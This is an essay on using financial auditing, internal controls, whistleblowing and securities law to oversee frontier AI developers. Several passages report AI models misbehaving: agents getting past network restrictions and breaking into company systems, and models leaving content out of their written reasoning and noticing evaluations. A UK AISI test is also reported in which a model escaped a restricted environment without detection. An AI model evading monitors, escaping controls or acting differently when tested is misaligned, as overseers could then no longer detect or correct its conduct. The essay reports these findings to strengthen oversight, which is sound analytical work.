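# Financial regulation, auditing and whistleblowing as templates for overseeing AI developers

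## What incentive-driven misconduct is and why AI developers are exposed to it

Incentive-driven misconduct is rule-breaking or deception that people commit because their pay, targets or competitive position reward it. For example, a bank employee might open accounts nobody asked for to meet a sales quota, or a finance director might book next year's revenue early to lift the share price. Financial regulators have tried to curb such misconduct for about a century, and their tools now include outside audits, resident bank examiners, rewards for informants, fines, and industry bodies that police their own members. Researchers, lawmakers and some AI executives want to apply these tools to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks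 as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Misconduct differs from honest error and from lawful risk-taking, though they can look alike from outside. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. On that account, this was an honest error. If an engineer had understood the traffic and kept quiet to protect a launch, the same two months of silence would have been misconduct. Outsiders need records from the time to tell the two apart, because the difference depends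 on what people knew and what they stood to gain.

Lawful risk-taking is easier to recognise. A bank may lend to borrowers who may not repay, while staying within its capital rules. A developer may publish a frank assessment that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, where no law forbids it. Only a new rule would prevent either case, since nothing is hidden for better detection to find.

At a frontier developer, misconduct could take several forms:

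- Staff cut an evaluation short (an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves) and let readers believe they finished it.
- They run a test several ways and print only the most reassuring result in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards when it comes out.
- The company breaks a commitment in its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
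- Managers hide an incident.

Shortening a test becomes misconduct when a rule or a public promise called for the full test, or when the company hides the change.

### Why rewarding the measurable starves the rest

Incentive-driven misconduct doesn't require bad people. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the underlying mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks.

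Anyone can check whether a model launched on time, but it is far harder to check whether testers looked hard enough for safety problems, because a lazy test and a thorough test of a harmless model both end in "no problem found". Suppose an employee puts effort t₁ into the launch and t₂ into testing, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and the company pays a bonus b per unit of launch work because that is all it can measure. The employee works on the launch until one more unit of work costs them as much as the bonus pays (C₁ = b). They test only until more testing becomes a burden (C₂ = 0), which may still be a fair amount, since most people will do some conscientious work on a flat wage.

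Now raise the bonus a little. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as it does when both draw on the same working week, the cross-derivative C₁₂ is positive and testing changes at the rate

dt₂/db = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive for any ordinary convex cost, so testing falls even though nobody has cut its budget or told anyone to skimp on it. In the extreme case, where an hour of work is equally demanding whichever task it goes to, any launch bonus, however small, reduces the time spent on testing to zero.

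Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is often to weaken or remove the bonus for the measured task, or to split the jobs so that the people doing the unmeasured work have no stake in the measured task. For an AI developer, that would mean testers whose pay does not depend on the launch date. In their model, people neglect unmeasured work, which need not break any rule. Misconduct becomes a risk when someone requires that work. A team that has not tested properly by its deadline can then either miss the deadline or misrepresent the testing.

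### What competition does to honesty

Companies face a version of the same problem when the market rewards speed and outsiders cannot see how careful a company is. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) gives detailed evidence from New York's vehicle emissions tests that competition can corrupt a safety check.

New York licenses private garages to test cars. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the next year, and their repair business is worth far more than the test fee. Upkeep on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, was estimated at $2,200 a year.

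The researchers took all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 facilities carried out from 2007 through 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Cars of the same make, model, age and mileage, in the same neighbourhood, passed more often at facilities with more rivals nearby. Each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

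Crowded areas might differ in ways other than competition, so the evidence that competition matters comes from which garages and cars showed the effect. Garages that test only their own organisation's fleet, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around, were also no more likely to pass where competition was greater. Pass rates rose with competition about four times as steeply at garages in their first year as at established ones.

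The most useful comparison for anyone designing oversight is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several "readiness indicators" that come back only after substantial driving. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which makes the newer cars harder to cheat on. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars but had close to no effect among the newer ones, even though the garages had the same customers and rivals in both cases.

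The study is limited because Bennett and colleagues inferred fraud from pass rates instead of observing it directly, and because garages that cannot compete on price are an unusual case. The garages are also inspectors, so they are more like an auditor paid by a developer than like the developer itself.

By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which product-market competition deterred corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved lost ground in the product market, but the loss was significant only when they had strong competitors. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small firms avoid competition-driven misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by finding niches, or if the ethical choice provokes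 an emotional reaction.

The findings probably differ because some customers object to the misconduct and others don't. Motorists wanted the false pass, whereas customers who dislike a firm's conduct, and can see it, will leave if competition gives them an alternative. AI customers notice wrong answers and outages, but they can hardly tell whether a developer spent three weeks or three days testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The harm from a bad test would also fall mostly on strangers. The garages are therefore the closer comparison for that part of safety work.

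### The pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer changing its promises in response to its rivals, partly because it explained its reasons in writing. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 others followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

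Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stricter ones, including security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

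The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also report a second reason for the change, which matters more for oversight. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any rule has this flaw if it lets a party decide whether to make a finding that would place a heavy burden on that party.

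They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept, and they value the regular risk reports it introduced in exchange, though they note that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its word.

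Under the definition above, the February decision is hard to class as misconduct, because Anthropic announced it, gave reasons, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But a promise that the company can repeal gives outsiders little to rely on when they would need it.

Critics went further on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build self-improving AI. They range from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 of them within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of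 lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories' complaint that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is half right about the February change, because the company did weaken its pledges for the future but said so in the policy's introduction.

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company at the frontier can lead its competitors to improve their practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives the example of recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they turned down, which then took an interest in it. Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that leading the field also speeds it up, but argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On lobbying, the essay describes Anthropic as a long-standing advocate of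 mandatory risk assessments and proposes laws that would also require testing, place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and limit the pace of development. Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

The essay, published on 30 November, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay, from November to January, was at least six weeks and was meant to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei called this substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the idea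 that investors always punish caution.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), published for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. These numbers come from a speculative model with wide error bars, and they leave out whatever the extra security and alignment work achieves. They do suggest that one company can change little by slowing down alone, which fits Rosenbacke and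 colleagues' point that each company can slow only its own pace.

### What finance offers, and four tests for it

That is the argument for checks that bind every developer at once. In an audit, a separate unit or an outside body checks a company's claims against its internal records. In an examination, government officials inspect the firm themselves, continuously or at regular intervals. A whistleblower programme receives tips from people who know about wrongdoing, and protects or pays them. Under self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces rules for its members, usually with a government agency above it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has already recommended much of this to policymakers, in a "trust but verify" approach built on third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

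Three enacted laws cover frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three draw on the safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily, and the laws include some protections for whistleblowers. The US Congress has passed no frontier AI law, though several bills are pending.

A mechanism from finance will work on AI developers only if four conditions all hold.

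1. Can an outsider check the claim? It has to be verifiable, meaning that a third party can check it well enough for a regulator or a court to act on the result. "We ran these tests on this version of the model" may qualify. "The model is safe" does not.
2. Does the checker gain by honesty? New York's garages lost customers by it.
3. Does the penalty exceed the gain? A company will discount any penalty by the chance of escaping it. After nearly 7,000 audits, and complaints from motorists, New York revoked 66 garages' licences in 2010 and suspended 109, yet the leniency still showed in the data. For a developer, the gain from a skipped test may be weeks of lead over rivals who are only months behind.
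4. Does the finding stay valid long enough? A car that passes in March is much the same car in June. A developer can retrain or replace a model in that time, and it can rewrite the promises an auditor would check it against: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

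## Which safety claims an outsider can check

Honest auditors and heavy fines achieve little if nobody can tell whether a company's claim is true, so verifiability comes first among the four conditions. Company accounts are the obvious comparison because outsiders have long checked them.

### What makes company accounts checkable

Accounting standards specify how companies must record events as numbers. A software firm that sells a one-year subscription for $1,200 on 1 December may count only $100 as revenue in December, because it has delivered only one month of service. An auditor who finds the whole $1,200 in December's revenue can call it an error without arguing about anyone's intentions.

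Many entries in a company's books can be checked against someone else's records. A company's bank knows how much cash it holds and its customers know what they owe, so an auditor can ask them directly. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that an account supposedly holding almost €4 billion did not exist. The letter confirming the balance had been forged.

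Auditors check a sample of invoices and estimate how much error the rest could contain. They also set a materiality threshold, below which an error is too small to matter to a reasonable investor, and use it to decide how much to test. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, though in 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that a smaller misstatement can still be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

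An auditor vouches only that a company's accounts follow the rules and contain no material misstatement, and a company whose accounts meet that standard can still go bankrupt the next year.

### From test logs to a model's goals

Some of AI developers' safety claims are about as easy to check as a cash balance, but no existing method can settle others. The table lists the claims from easiest to hardest to check.

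| Claim | What an outsider could check | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test on this version of the model." | Test logs and a digital fingerprint of the model file | Whether it was a good test |
| "The safety committee approved the launch." | Minutes, messages, interviews with members | Whether bad results ever reached the committee |
| "Training used this much computing power." | Cloud bills, chip purchases, electricity records | Training runs somewhere else |
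| "Our security controls keep thieves out." | Access logs, staff permissions, a hired team's attempts to break in | Whether a better-funded attacker would succeed |
| "The model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon." | Repeated and new tests | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out the ability |
| "The model has no misaligned goals" (goals that conflict with what its developer intends). | Its behaviour in tests and in use | How it would behave in situations nobody has tried |

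Outsiders need access more than science to check the claims near the top. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone with the right logs could have found the gap at the time, but an outsider with only the public product could not.

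In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff, with deeper access for audits meant to give more assurance. They also warn against judging a company by testing a model in isolation, since harm can come from a model that the company uses only internally.

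Claims about computing power have the best outside records. A cloud provider, a chip seller and an electricity company each hold part of the evidence, much as a bank holds a record of its client's cash. Fewer outside companies hold such records for a developer that owns its data centres, but it still has to buy chips and electricity.

Access alone is not enough to check the claims further down the table. One success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or set the wrong task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to find one without more hard tasks. Drawing on the trend in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged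 that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

For the successor model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR disclosed all this and worked unpaid. But a reader should treat the result as an expert's opinion of the developer's evidence, which is weaker than an independent measurement.

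Claims about a model's goals are even harder for an outsider to check. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they did not point to misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back. Network records can establish the misconfiguration, but the claim about goals is an interpretation of why the models acted as they did, which logs cannot confirm.

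AI also lacks an equivalent of accounting standards. Bommasani and colleagues point to the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Without that science, two developers can both truthfully report that their models passed a biological weapons test, even if one test was far easier than the other. A regulator could write common rules for the upper half of the table now, such as which records to keep and what counts as the same version of a model, but it can't do the same for measuring dangerous abilities until there are better tests.

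### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If the model fails on a fraction p of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

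If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that handles 100 million requests of this kind a day could then fail up to 100,000 times a day without contradicting the test. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

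Financial auditors can check a large balance with a small sample. Suppose a company's customers owe it $100 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $5 million. The auditor picks individual dollars at random and checks the invoice each belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be checked. If 60 checks find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that any overstatement is below $5 million. The sample size is 3 × 100 ÷ 5, where 3 is the standard factor for 95% confidence when no errors are found.

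A sample of sixty invoices is enough because the auditor can tolerate a 5% error rate, and because a false invoice can overstate the accounts by no more than its own amount. With AI, a single failure in many millions of responses could help somebody start an epidemic.

The auditor also samples from the actual invoices, whereas an AI tester writes questions and hopes they resemble what users will ask. The 0.1% limit holds only if they do. People who want to misuse a model keep rephrasing until something works, so their requests are not a random sample. Testing near-duplicate questions also weakens the result. If the 3,000 trials are really 100 rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to almost 10%.

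A developer can partly overcome this by searching the records of what its models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three of its four break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across this set, which contained the fourth break-in, in August while assembling material for METR.

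Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample of 141,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 850 chance of including any of them. A full search with a clear target is therefore much better than sampling for finding rare events. But it misses problems outside that target, and in this case an outsider would also need to know how often Claude overlooks its own misconduct.

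### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Outside testing assumes that a system behaves the same way during the test as at other times. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that were programmed to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road.

American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds and instruments analysed the exhaust. In 2013 a team from West Virginia University instead tested three diesels on the road with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the tests to compare American diesels with European ones, not to look for fraud. European diesels were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory.

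Both Volkswagens in the study met the standard on the rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the measuring equipment or argue that no diesel could comply.

The team published its results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update meant to fix the problem. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, tested updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then said they would not certify the 2016 models without a proper explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen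 employee defied instructions from management and told the California regulator that the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. The company formally admitted this on 3 September, and the federal agency made the case public on 18 September.

The cars' software detected emissions tests by tracking the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels spin while nobody steers, and the speeds follow a published pattern. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had put such software into about 11 million cars worldwide.

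More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because it could recognise the test rollers and produce clean results on them. The researchers exposed it by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, using instruments the manufacturer did not control, and comparing the results with an existing legal limit.

AI models may also behave differently when they are under test.

### Watching models in use

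For AI, the closest equivalent to measuring a vehicle on the road is monitoring, which means checking what a model does while it works. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the first model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. An investigator can use these records much as an auditor uses a ledger, provided they reflect what the model is really doing.

Monitors may be becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, interviewed 25 experts for a study on oversight. In May 2026 it introduced the study in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode. In December it published test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that let monitors catch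 a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the report, gives the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

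The institute told models to break out of a restricted environment in a simulation with weak defences. Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. The institute was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

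These experiments show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide anything in normal use, for which the institute gave no figures. The developers' own reports are consistent with the experiments, and companies have little reason to invent such bad news. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how easily GPT-6 Astra can be monitored. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, particularly where misbehaviour would be hard to hide or would take long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and it thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

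An oversight scheme that relies on reading models' reasoning may lose some of its evidence within a few model generations. This problem doesn't affect records of what a company's staff did and decided.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good test of how well an outsider can check the hardest claims. It covers the company's models as of 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round oversight unnoticed. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, because finding no severe misconduct is only weak evidence that there is none if models can hide it, but good evidence if they can't. Anthropic lists this dependence among the report's limitations, along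 with the possibility that models notice tests more often than it believes.

METR's staff reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive. Limited capability is an uncomfortable basis for reassurance, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

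Reviewers of Anthropic's risk report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic left out specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Even so, readers of the public version were likely to think better of the monitoring than METR did.

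Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the risk report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of the evidence and not the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A second METR team got much deeper access, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team agreed that the catastrophic risk from this was low in July, but in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Williams and Freund had described the developer's incentive not to declare such a crossing. The disagreement is a good reason to let somebody other than the developer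 decide whether a threshold has been crossed. It doesn't prove that the incentive influenced Anthropic's judgment, since METR and Anthropic were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did use its right to redact this time, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Redaction had mattered less in METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. The report on that study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

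An audit can still be reliable when its evidence is confidential. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers, but a regulator can inspect them later and punish careless work. METR's readers have only METR's description of the evidence withheld from them.

### Banks' risk models are hard to check too

An AI model's dangerousness can't be counted the way cash and invoices can, but neither can large parts of a bank's accounts, which are estimates. Accounting rules sort assets by how their owners value them, and the lowest category, Level 3, holds those valued using important inputs that have no market price, such as an unusual derivative. The bank values these assets with its own model, and an auditor can question the assumptions but has no market price to compare with the result.

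The international rules known as Basel II let banks, with their supervisor's approval, use their own models to decide how much capital they needed. A bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it had to hold against the loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how German banks used this freedom. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the standard formula.

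Banks underreported risk, and those that stood to gain more from doing so underreported it more. In a 2016 version of the study, the banks' risk models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans assessed with these models defaulted more often than other loans, yet the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and did not report it to the supervisor.

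*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found something similar in banks' trading. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. After a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure noticeably more often in the next quarter. Underreporting was especially high when the whole financial system was under strain, when supervisors most needed the numbers.

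So the objection overstates the difference, but it is partly right. Loans default every year and trading desks make or lose money every day, so outsiders could eventually compare the banks' predictions with results. Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk against a run of past catastrophes. With AI, the comparison is possible only for smaller, frequent events, such as a monitor missing misbehaving agents that testers have planted.

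The bank regulators' response may be the more useful lesson. In 2017 they agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, may not be set below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give, even if the bank's own models produce a lower figure. This limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, even if nobody notices that it is optimistic. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards of every frontier developer, whatever the developer's own risk report concludes.

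### What listed developers must tell investors

Some frontier developers already have to make statements that a court can test, because they sell shares to the public. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have done so for years, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. A company going public in the United States files a registration statement with the SEC, and Mowshowitz noted on 27 October that Anthropic had filed one. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits something needed to keep it from misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

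The company must then file annual and interim reports. These must describe the main risks to its business and any known trends likely to affect its results, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify them personally. Since 2023, SEC rules have also required the company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An outside auditor checks the financial statements, but no comparable auditor checks what the company writes about the safety of its models. Securities law also contains no general duty to publish safety test results.

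What a company must disclose depends largely on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and its size in light of everything else the company does. Both tests concern what matters to an investor's decision, which can differ greatly from what matters to public safety.

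Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model causes a disaster that kills a million people and bankrupts the company. The public's expected loss is 100 lives a year. The shareholders' expected loss is $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the value of their shares, which is much less than a share price commonly moves in a day. If the disaster killed a hundred million people, the shareholders' loss would be the same, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Investors may also care about their own lives and the rest of their savings, but the legal test is about their decisions as shareholders in this company.

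Whether an AI incident is material also depends on the company's size. An incident that would be material for Anthropic, which depends on its models for its income, might not be for Alphabet, which also has a very large advertising business.

The Volkswagen case shows how late investor protection can come. In 2019 the SEC sued the company, alleging that it had raised more than $13 billion from American investors in 2014 and 2015 while senior executives knew that its diesel cars far exceeded emissions limits. Others had exposed the excess emissions more than three years before the suit.

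Securities law also makes it safer to be vague. Courts usually treat phrases like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, too general for any reasonable investor to rely on. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule for misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. Investors must identify a statement that the silence made misleading. A developer that writes "we ran these tests on the final model before release" therefore takes on a legal risk that a less forthcoming rival avoids. A law requiring all frontier developers to make the same specific statements would remove the rival's advantage. It could sensibly start with the claims in the upper half of the table.

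## Internal controls, internal audit and incident reports

An outsider who checks a company's claims works mostly from records made by its own staff. Financial regulators therefore care how a firm divides the work of taking risks, limiting them and checking that the limits hold.

Banks usually divide responsibility for managing risk among three groups. At a bank that lends to property developers, for example, the lending team picks the borrowers and is responsible for the risk and for staying within the rules. A risk and compliance function sets those rules, such as a cap on loans to any one borrower, and monitors whether the lenders follow them. Internal audit checks both groups by sampling loan files to see whether anyone broke the cap and whether the risk function noticed.

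The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, reports to a committee of directors who don't work for the company. Under a Federal Reserve policy for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, this person should normally report to the chief executive on everyday matters such as budgets. If the bank has them report to someone below the chief executive instead, the directors should record why. An auditor who reports to the head of lending, for example, will find it awkward to criticise the bank's lending.

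At a frontier developer, the teams that train and test models would be responsible for managing the risk. A safety and security function would set the conditions for training and release, and internal auditors would check that both had done their jobs.

### What executives have to sign

In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, found that finance staff had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which inflated profits. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief and Cooper's boss, was behind the scheme and asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and in June WorldCom announced a $3.8 billion misstatement.

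Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month, also responding to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each periodic report that they have read it, that they know of no material falsehood in it, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They must also have told the outside auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers. Many executives in turn ask the managers below them to sign similar certificates.

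Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess each year whether their company's controls over financial reporting work. They must disclose any material weakness, which is a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would not be prevented or caught in time. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives a separate opinion on the controls.

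The evidence on Section 404 is mixed. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared small companies just above and below the size at which the duty first applied. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, but the costs lowered their market value. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that had underlying control weaknesses and later had to correct their accounts, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. Disclosing a weakness embarrasses an executive immediately, and many evidently prefer to risk embarrassment later.

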